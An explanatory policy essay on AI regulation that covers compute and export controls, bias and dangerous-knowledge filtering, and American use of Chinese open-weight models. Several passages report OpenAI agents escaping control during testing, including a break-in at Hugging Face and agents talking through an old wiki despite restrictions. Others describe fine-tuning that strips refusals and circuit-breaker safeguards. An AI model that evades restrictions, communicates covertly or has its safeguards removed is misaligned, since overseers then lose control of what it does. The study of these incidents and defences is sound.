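California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit appears to single the company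 out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

The suit gives some support to the case against special rules for models. Bonta relies on a general law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Neither is specific to AI, yet the state can use both against a model developer. But enforcing them is slow. Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack and is still asking a judge to order changes. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also says OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents. A standing duty to report such incidents would have entitled the state to that information before it had to investigate.

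The break-in changed the views of two of the argument's best-known supporters, Kapoor and Narayanan. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They still think context is important, and parts of the episode support this. Some OpenAI agents under evaluation had used an old wiki site to communicate with each other despite restrictions. A developer that tested one agent alone could miss what hundreds might do together.

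### Capabilities that come with the model

A model can also have a dangerous skill before anyone builds a product on it. The agents in the July break-in found the software flaw themselves, and no application company had given them that ability.

Kapoor and Narayanan now call cyberattacks an urgent risk, because agents can carry them out autonomously. If a developer releases a model that can do this, anyone who gets past the safeguards or steals the weights can use that ability.

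None of this contradicts their 2024 claim, which was about whether a model is safe. A capability does harm only when a person or an agent uses it against a target that can't withstand it. They also recommended testing what an attacker could do with a model, as an early warning. But that warning helps developers as well as defenders. The developer can restrict who gets the model or monitor how customers use it, while the owner of a company network can only prepare for an attack. Capability tests thus give lawmakers a reason to put some duties on the developer, even if the tests can't establish whether the model is "safe".

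### Users the law can't reach

Rules on uses work only if somebody can enforce them against the user. That is easier with a hospital, which has an address and a reputation to protect, than with a criminal gang abroad, which may have neither and is already breaking laws against fraud and hacking. Open-weight models make enforcement harder because people can download and run them almost anywhere, including in countries where the authorities won't cooperate.

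For such users, the alternative to regulating the model is to defend the target. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses block phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the choice as whether to "armor the sheep" or "defang the wolves". Limiting a model's ability to attack may also reduce its ability to do useful work, while a better email scanner leaves the model just as useful to honest users.

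Wang and colleagues suggest looking for places to defend along what they call the risk chain, the steps between a harmful intention and the harm. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs biological knowledge, then materials, equipment and a laboratory, and then a way to spread it. Governments can screen orders for biological materials, license the researchers who handle dangerous ones and set security rules for laboratories. These checks work no matter which AI model the person consulted, or whether they used AI at all.

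AI can also weaken the chain, perhaps by combining several steps into one, finding a route that needs only unrestricted materials, or speeding up work that was previously slow enough to deter people. Regulators therefore have to check which obstacle each safeguard depends on. Controls on materials may still work if AI mainly supplies knowledge, but removing sensitive methods from published papers probably won't, because a model may supply what the editors removed.

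Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this kind of resilience central to their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping models from spreading or on alignment, which means training models to act as intended. Their November essay treats alignment as one part of a broad set of defences and resilience as the most neglected part. This position is less sweeping than the title of the 2024 essay suggests, and it leaves room for duties on developers.

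Resilience is a heavy burden, and it often falls on people who had no part in building the model. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in 2024. For example, realistic video used to be good evidence that something had happened, and now everyone has to learn other ways to check. They thought developers had a moral responsibility to bear some of this burden but saw no legal way to make them. A developer that doesn't pay for the defences also has less reason to prevent the misuse.

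Defences can also arrive late. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is being built into American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan now think more capable agents could plausibly shift the advantage in cybersecurity towards attackers. They aren't certain, but they want urgent action to help defenders.

Where defence might fail or come too late, Wang and colleagues would allow rules on the model itself under three conditions. Regulating uses must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule must do more good than harm. A model-level rule against biased hiring fails the first condition, because regulators can find employers and examine their decisions. A rule against helping with bioweapons could meet the first two, since nobody can undo a pandemic,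 but whether it meets the third depends on how much medical research it would block. A rule requiring developers to contain models during testing would apply before customers use them, so there is no customer conduct to regulate and no product for customers to lose. Severity is harder to establish, because the July break-in did limited damage and the argument for the rule depends largely on what more capable models could do if they got out.

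## The case for controls on chips and cloud computing

A foreign army or a criminal gang can ignore a law on how it uses AI, but it can't train a large model without thousands of specialised chips. Controls on chips, and on the data centres that rent them out, therefore appeal to people who worry about users the law can't reach. Curl and Rozenshtein also see value in such controls where a harm is so diffuse that no single defendant is responsible, or where an agency couldn't monitor every user.

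### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can use computing power to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence which systems get built. They base this argument on four properties of computing power.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep someone from having it. Nvidia, for example, can withhold a chip by not shipping it. Data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack this property, because anyone who has the file can copy it and pass it on. Curl and Rozenshtein illustrate excludability with the fact that a chip working at full capacity for one user can't serve another, but economists call that property rivalry. Rivalry also helps enforcement, because a smuggler can't copy a chip the way a thief can copy a stolen model.

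Computing power is also easier to measure than data or algorithms. An official can look up how many operations a chip performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, then add up the total for a building. Data can be measured in terabytes, but a terabyte of spam is much less useful to a developer than a terabyte of laboratory notes, and algorithms lack even a crude unit like that.

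Large-scale computing is easier to detect than a new training method, which can fit in a short document or a researcher's memory. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips in data centres that use a great deal of power, and some of these data centres are visible in satellite images. The images don't show what the chips inside are doing, so an inspector would still have to find that out.

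The remaining property is that there are few suppliers, some with almost the whole market for their product. Data partly shares this property. Curl and Rozenshtein describe data brokers and labelling companies as relatively concentrated, though anyone can scrape a website. Algorithms don't share it, since anyone can use a published method.

All four properties weaken as the amount of computing power shrinks. A government can find a data centre with 50,000 chips, but it is very unlikely to find one person running a small model at home.

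### Export controls

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a new rule into force. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the export restrictions.

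The rule works by controlling the supply of chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

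A customer's ownership is traced up to its ultimate parent, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is a Chinese customer. A change of use can also require a licence. An operator that bought chips to serve Malaysian banks, for example, would need one before switching more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

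The rule also requires licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers will divert them from those countries. American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The removed parts include an export category for model weights.

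*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US government still allows direct sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of next-generation Blackwell chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that this bill and two others were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. None of the three is law until the defence bill passes. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to strip a similar measure from that year's defence bill.

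The Match Act, also in the package, would apply further up the supply chain by pressing US allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The United States needs its allies' help because ASML, which makes such equipment, is Dutch. Reuters also describes a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. That act isn't one of the three bills in the defence package, but the November rule already covers some of what it would do.

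### Reporting and checks built into chips

A government can also require information about chips without restricting who gets them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports exporters must file under the November rule cover only some shipments to five countries, so they are a poor substitute for a register of large clusters.

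Export licences achieve little if chips don't stay where they are licensed to go. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, was involved in smuggling Nvidia products to China, the Business Times reports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The third bill in the defence package, the Chip Security Act, is meant to detect such diversion.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported to, or moved within, a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the chip. It could be an inspection, a signed statement from the company, or a signal from the chip itself. These options differ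 greatly in strength. A company that smuggles chips can also sign a false statement. Rehman points out that the bill specifies "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

A signal from the chip is harder to fake. One way to do it is for a server at a known location to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler could delay the reply, which would make the chip look further away, but couldn't speed it up. (This assumes that no other device can answer in the chip's place.)

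Whether this is practical is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. His account is still some evidence against the trade group's position, since Nvidia knows its own chips and has a commercial reason to call tracking impossible.

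A location check can't reveal who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia that a Beijing company rents over the internet would pass, so the rental rule is also needed. Some researchers have also proposed chip components that would let regulators verify large training runs without exposing trade secrets. This idea needs more technical research, and none of the bills Reuters describes appears to require it.

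### What a cloud provider can do that a chipmaker can't

When a government puts a company on an export control list, the company may keep operating for a while because it still has the chips it bought earlier and shipments can take time to stop. A cloud provider can cut off access in seconds, as a bank can freeze an account. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore compare cloud rules to financial regulation and chip rules to trade regulation.

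A cloud provider can also be more selective than a chipmaker. It can close one account without affecting others, or limit a customer it finds suspicious to a small amount of computing power while it asks questions. It could use its billing records to report unusually large jobs at little extra cost. A chipmaker generally has to decide before the sale, when it knows only what the buyer has told it.

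Either kind of action depends on knowing who the customer is. Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities, and President Trump ordered a similar requirement for cloud providers in 2021. Biden's 2023 order added AI-specific reporting duties, under which providers would tell the government when foreign customers used more than a set amount of computing power. Curl and Rozenshtein described the requirement as "in flux" in March 2026. The November rule also gives operators a reason to check their customers, because they can't tell whether they need a licence without finding out who ultimately owns those customers, but it does nothing to identify American customers.

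Other proposals would use cloud providers to supervise model developers. In 2024 BIS proposed that providers and their clients report on advanced AI projects, including their cybersecurity and the results of required safety tests. Some researchers would also bar providers from starting training runs above a certain size without a government license. The United States has no such licensing system.

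Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, suggested that cloud providers check what customers are computing as well as who they are. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, described the idea while the EU was still debating its AI Act. A provider would assess whether a job was likely to produce a formula for a medicine or to train a cyber weapon. This is much harder than checking a customer's identity, because the billing records for both jobs would show thousands of chips doing similar arithmetic for weeks. To distinguish the jobs, the provider would have to ask the customer, who might lie, or inspect the code and data, which could expose trade secrets.

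Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials could also abuse the power to cut off customers by targeting companies the governing party dislikes. A bank customer whose account is frozen can go to court, and a cloud customer would need a similar right of appeal.

### Blunt rules and substitutes

Chips do the same arithmetic for cancer research as for weapons design, so a rule on chips can't separate the two. The November rule mostly sorts customers by nationality instead. A Shanghai drug company that rents more than the threshold amount faces the same licence requirement as a Chinese military contractor. Officials can consider purpose when they review a licence application, and the rule exempts commercial programs that recommend things such as videos or products. But officials who approve a licence for drug research can't easily check what the chips are used for afterwards.

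This objection is much weaker against some measures than others. An export ban takes chips away from medical researchers, but a reporting duty only requires them to fill in a form, and a location check shouldn't affect them at all unless somebody moves their chips. Finding out where advanced AI is being developed therefore burdens other chip users far less than preventing its development would.

Restrictions also encourage substitutes, so they may work less well the longer they last. Chinese chipmakers already have a large share of their home market for AI servers. Some analysts argue that American controls have helped them by encouraging investment, while others think this effect is exaggerated. Renting is another substitute, and Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China because they expected tighter rules. If American cloud providers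 have to turn such customers away, foreign providers that can get chips may take them. A third substitute is efficiency. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have found ways to train models with less computing power partly because it couldn't get more.

Policymakers can respond by tightening the restrictions, as the Match Act would do for chipmaking machines, or by loosening them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, whom Curl and Rozenshtein cite, argued in 2025 that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them, because the owner keeps control of rented chips. Renting would also give Chinese companies less reason to develop their own chips. The November rule now requires a licence for large-scale renting as well, which closes a loophole but gives up some of the leverage that Egan and Heim wanted to keep.

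### Computation as a stand-in for capability

Chip and cloud rules count operations, but lawmakers care about what a model can do. (Compute thresholds in laws on models have the same problem.) The link between the two weakens as developers find better training methods. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then a capability that takes *C*₀ operations today will take

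*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *rᵗ*

after *t* years. Suppose *r* is 3. What took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years.

The November rule's threshold of 12 million units equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for the 16-bit operations common in AI training. The table gives the time a Chinese customer renting just under that amount from one data centre would need to reach a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

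| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after three years | Training time just under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 193 days |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 57 days |
| Tenfold | 10²³ | 37 hours |

Real training runs don't keep chips at full speed, so they would take longer than the times in the table, but the comparison between rows still holds. A threshold that makes a training run impractical today could, by late 2029, allow the same run to finish within two months, unless BIS lowers the threshold.

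The right value of *r* is uncertain, and a wrong guess greatly changes the estimated training time. A regulator who expected the computation needed to halve every year would think that this training run would still take 193 days in three years' time, but it would take 37 hours if the computation needed fell tenfold a year.

Hardware controls remain useful as methods improve, because better methods help companies with many chips as well as companies with few. Suppose a restricted developer has a hundredth of the computing power of an unrestricted one and learns of every new method immediately. If better methods divide the computing power needed for a given capability by *r* each year, the restricted developer will reach each capability ln 100 / ln *r* years later. That is 4.2 years if *r* is 3, and two years if *r* is 10. Controls can therefore delay a rival, perhaps long enough for software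 companies to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but they can't permanently stop the rival from reaching a given capability.

### Whether earlier is always safer

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, argues for regulating as early in the chain as possible. Its *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* divides the creation of AI into hardware and algorithms, training, deployment and use, and holds that the later the stage a government regulates, the higher the risk. A rule on use depends on perhaps millions of people obeying it. A rule on deployment depends only on the developers, but a model could still escape or leak before release. A rule on training could prevent a dangerous model from being created, if developers comply. Limits on hardware and algorithms would make such a model difficult to train even for a developer that wanted to break the law.

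The July break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this case. OpenAI's models did the damage during testing, so a rule on deployment or use would have come too late. But export controls would not have affected OpenAI, an American company that could get its chips legally. Only a limit on chips or training inside the United States would have done so.

PauseAI's argument also assumes that an early rule works about as well as a late one. If criminals would misuse a model 1,000 times, a rule on use that stops 99% of the attempts leaves 10. A hardware rule with a 50% chance of preventing the model leaves either none or 1,000, an average of 500. The rule on use is far better if each misuse is a small fraud. But if any one of them could start a pandemic, 10 misuses are as disastrous as 1,000, and the hardware rule is better because it might prevent them all. PauseAI is mainly worried about human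 extinction, so its ranking makes sense for its purpose, but the ranking doesn't apply to harms like biased hiring or invented blood tests.

Early controls also suit algorithms less well than hardware, because algorithms lack the properties that make chips controllable. PauseAI would restrict the publication of new designs such as the transformer, which it credits with nearly all recent progress in AI. A government could forbid its own researchers to publish such a design, but it would have trouble noticing if they shared the idea privately, and couldn't take it back afterwards.

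The ranking also leaves out drawbacks. A limit on training hardware would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. PauseAI would accept that delay to reduce the risk of extinction, but someone who thinks the risk is very small would not.

### Which harms hardware rules can reach

How controls on chips and cloud computing can help depends on when a harm requires a lot of computation. A foreign army that wants its own leading model needs a huge amount for training, so chip controls can slow it down where courts can't. An attack by hundreds of AI agents needs computing power for as long as it lasts, so a cloud provider that notices the attack can stop it by cutting off that power. The same is true of thieves who want to run a stolen large model for thousands of customers.

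Hardware controls can help prevent an AI model from giving advice on making a biological weapon only if they are applied before the model exists or before its weights spread. Training the model may take months on thousands of chips, but the dangerous conversation takes one user a few hours and looks like any other in a cloud provider's billing records. The controls therefore have to use the amount of computation in training as a measure of danger, and that measure becomes less reliable every year.

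Controls on chips and cloud computing can do almost nothing about a hiring tool that rejects qualified women or a clinical summary that gives the wrong dose. These harms come from lawful companies using modest amounts of computing power in ordinary ways. Restricting chips might reduce the number of such products, but it would not make them fairer or more accurate. The controls also can't stop a fraudster who runs a small open-weight model on a laptop, because there is no large cluster to detect or cloud account to close.

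## What applications inherit from the models they are built on

Rules that give each layer its own duties depend on each layer being able to fix its own faults. For example, a legislature might require the company behind a hiring tool to test it for bias. If the company finds bias that comes from the foundation model, and no change to its own product can remove it, the law has put the duty on the wrong layer.

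A passed-down fault starts in the model and survives adaptation. A model that learned a wrong dose from an outdated textbook may repeat it in every product that uses the model. An overwritten fault also starts in the model, but fine-tuning or some other change by the application company removes it. Adaptation can also make a safe model less safe by overwriting its safeguards. A downstream fault arises outside the model. If a hospital's notes software looks up the wrong patient's record, even a perfect model will summarise the wrong tests.

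An application company can swap the model as one way to tell these faults apart. If invented blood tests disappear, they probably came from the old model. If they continue, the software around the model is probably the cause, unless both models make the same mistake. Researchers have run more careful versions of this test for bias and for dangerous knowledge, and the results for the two were nearly opposite.

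### Bias

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether reducing bias in a pretrained model also reduces it after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, for two tasks. One was to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to flag toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

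For the biographies, they measured the bias in each occupation *y* as

bias(*y*) = P(correct | *y*, she/her) / P(correct | *y*, he/him).

A value of 1 means the classifier recognises both groups equally often. An employer that used a classifier with a low value for surgeons might overlook surgeons whose biographies originally said "she".

Before fine-tuning, the researchers tried to remove the bias by subtracting it from the model's representations of words. In other runs, they added random noise to those representations or started from a model with no pretraining. None of this changed the results for biographies much. The finished classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had said "he" as one whose biography had said "she", however strong the debiasing was.

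The model without pretraining was trained only on the biographies, but its biases across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained model's. The fine-tuning data alone was enough to produce nearly the same pattern. In a regression, a 10% rise in the share of she/her biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the bias ratio, while an upstream improvement as large as the one debiasing had achieved for nurses was associated with a rise of only 0.5%.

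Application companies may still struggle to fix bias themselves. When the researchers balanced the number of she/her and he/him biographies in each occupation, the pretrained model's bias hardly changed. In the toxicity task, deleting every comment that mentioned a group reduced the bias only if the model had no pretraining. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had already learned from the web that people often use words like "gay" as insults. Simple edits to the fine-tuning data couldn't remove this inherited bias. The researchers recommend better data and checks for harm in the setting where the classifier will be used.

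An earlier experiment found more support for upstream measures. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a model to reduce bias, then fine-tuned it again for a different task without that goal. In tests on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and working out whom a pronoun refers to, they found that the improvement could carry over. Steed and colleagues don't see a conflict with their own results, because Jin's method is a form of fine-tuning, whereas theirs edited the model's word representations. A law requiring developers to "reduce bias" would cover both methods, though editing word representations seems to do little for the finished product.

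Baksi and colleagues went further in the title of a later paper, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), but "all" is too strong for the evidence from the toxicity task. It is also unclear how well any of this applies to current products, because RoBERTa is small and old, and both of Steed's tasks were classification. Many application companies now write instructions for a model without fine-tuning it, so they have less opportunity to overwrite its biases, and more of those biases may reach their products.

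### Dangerous knowledge

A model that never learned a fact differs from one that learned it and was then trained not to reveal it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

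The researchers tested the models on published biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so the researchers dropped the ones that other models could guess without seeing the question. The filtered models knew much less of this biology than a model trained on unfiltered data, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance.

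The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering remained effective over 10,000 training steps, while safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred.

That is a large relative improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about the absolute improvement. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training text. The stand-in dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

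In the experiment more relevant to an ordinary application company, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia articles, with no dangerous text. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. But a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text, quickly lost its effect. So a company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents could accidentally destroy a safeguard.

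Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they lacked certain facts but could still read a biology paper and answer questions about it. Circuit breaking helped in this case, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

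How bad this is depends on who has the text. A person who can find the right paper can usually read it too, so the model may add little. The weakness can even be useful for models that stay on a developer's servers, because the developer could connect the model to a restricted library for vetted researchers and withhold the library from everyone else. This avoids some of the bluntness that critics dislike in rules on models.

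The method also seems to work only for facts. When other researchers filtered toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that insulting someone takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text, while a laboratory technique appears in only a few documents.

### Faults that no single component has

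Evaluators can look for bias and dangerous knowledge in a particular model or dataset, but Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe faults that come from the way components interact. In their example, an employee tells the company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's classifier labels the combined information a crisis. A language model then receives the crisis plan and writes a serious reply to match. The company ends up with a formal report about someone who had a stressful moment, even though each component may have done what its maker intended.

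Neumann and Singh call this a cascade and look at it in two ways. In a component cascade, the effects of databases, filters, instructions and models build on each other. In a stakeholder cascade, different organisations control those components, so each sees only its own part.

They argue that the usual evaluations miss cascades for different reasons. An audit of the model tests it on standard questions, without the database or the crisis classifier. An audit of the application might catch the unnecessary report, but it treats the product as a black box, so it can't show which component to change. It could also miss the problem if the testers never thought of a stressed employee with a deadline. Open weights don't solve this, because the software around an open model can still be secret.

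Testing every combination of settings isn't realistic. With five components that each have three settings, there are 15 settings to test one at a time but 3⁵ = 243 combinations. With ten components, there are 30 settings and 59,049 combinations. If an AI agent picks its own tools while it works, an auditor can't even list the combinations in advance.

The argument is conceptual, and the chatbot is hypothetical. Neumann and Singh do not measure how often cascades cause harm or how many of them current audits miss. An application audit that found the false crisis report would be enough to stop the company from launching the chatbot, even if nobody knew the cause. The cause matters when someone has to repair the product or pay for the damage. Their case is therefore stronger for the record-keeping across companies that they suggest than for a new round of testing at every layer.

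### Chinese models inside American products

A company can't check for inherited faults if it doesn't know which model its application is built on. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had opened the investigation in April. Three companies gave them documents and briefings.

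Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese companies. It had made "non-trivial" use of 25 families of Chinese models, which means at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

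The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI and sold Composer 2 under its own name. The public found out only because an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, customers who wanted to avoid Moonshot's models, or just test for their known faults, would not have known that Composer 2 was built on one.

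The companies have ordinary commercial reasons, which the chairmen acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes them as recognising that the models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang had written that the company's code reviewer gives simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5 without losing code quality. Quartz (2026) adds that DoorDash's research lab found both models better and cheaper than the Anthropic models it had used before. American alternatives are limited, and the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees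 reviewed.

The committees' conclusions go further than these company details, and some have much better support than others.

| Claim | Basis | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are widely used in the US economy | Three companies' own accounts, and a 41% share of downloads from the leading site for open models | How typical the three are, and how many downloads led to a product |
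| Removing the models later would take years and cost billions | The earlier removal of Huawei and ZTE network equipment, for which Congress funded a $5 billion programme | Whether models are as hard to replace as equipment |
| Some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics | Tests by independent researchers | Whether the flaw survives in products that adapt those models |
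| Chinese developers copied capabilities from American models on an industrial scale | A September advisory from three US security agencies | How much the Chinese government knew (the agencies think it was probably aware) |
| Beijing wants lasting foreign dependence on its models | State policy, subsidies, and Chinese researchers' own description of the strategy | Whether and how it would exploit that dependence |

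The comparison with Huawei is the weakest part of the chairmen's argument. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But DoorDash estimates six months for its hardest case, and the chairmen's own foreword says that replacing models "can take months of work". The chairmen have a better argument about tracing. A company can find a radio on a tower, but a model is harder to trace because someone can download it, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product, as Anysphere did. If nobody knows where the models are, even quick replacements could take a long time to organise.

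Data theft is a smaller worry when the models are hosted on American servers. According to IANS, the committees accept that this makes user data much less likely to go directly to China. Airbnb and DoorDash also said they had never paid a Chinese developer.

Some of the most specific evidence of danger concerns attackers rather than these companies. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Bot Mutiny reports that, by the committees' account, the model at first refused about 95% of harmful requests, but an estimated $4,400 of work overwrote this safeguard, cutting its refusal rate to between 3% and 6%. Keeping the model out of American companies would not prevent this, because an attacker can download the model anyway.

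The report's 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The committees would keep models developed in China out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, apart from a few waivers, out of government systems and federal contracts. They also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models and scrutiny of American firms that sell training data to Chinese labs.

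Most of the published criticism came before the report. In July, nearly 200 American startups, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, urged the Trump administration not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports their warning that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese industry experts in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is state media and the startups want cheap models, so neither is neutral.

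The startups and the committees may disagree less than this suggests. The startups opposed a broad ban and asked for targeted safeguards, and the committees' proposed bans cover only government work and critical infrastructure, so they would not affect Airbnb's support assistant. The two sides still disagree about whether a model's nationality is a good basis for a safeguard. Nationality is a crude test for faults, since an American model can write insecure code and a Chinese model may be harmless once a company has fine-tuned it to summarise phone calls. It makes more sense as a test for dependence, because examining a model's outputs cannot reveal whether its developer will change the licence or withhold the next version.

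### Where upstream duties are needed

Dangerous knowledge is the clearest case for a duty on the model developer. The developer chooses the pretraining data, and an application company that receives a finished model can't change it. Filtering dangerous material out of that data takes little computing power, and the effect survives ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall released copies. It would also remove some knowledge that legitimate biologists use, though they could give the model the papers they need. The main reason for caution is that O'Brien and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and those results fall well short of showing that a leading model couldn't help with a real weapon.

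Developers have to install refusals and similar safeguards, but these may not survive fine-tuning, so whoever fine-tunes a model should test it again afterwards. How much of the developer's legal responsibility they should also take on is a separate question. For open-weight models, a rule based on refusals at release would measure a safeguard that a determined user can remove for a few thousand dollars.

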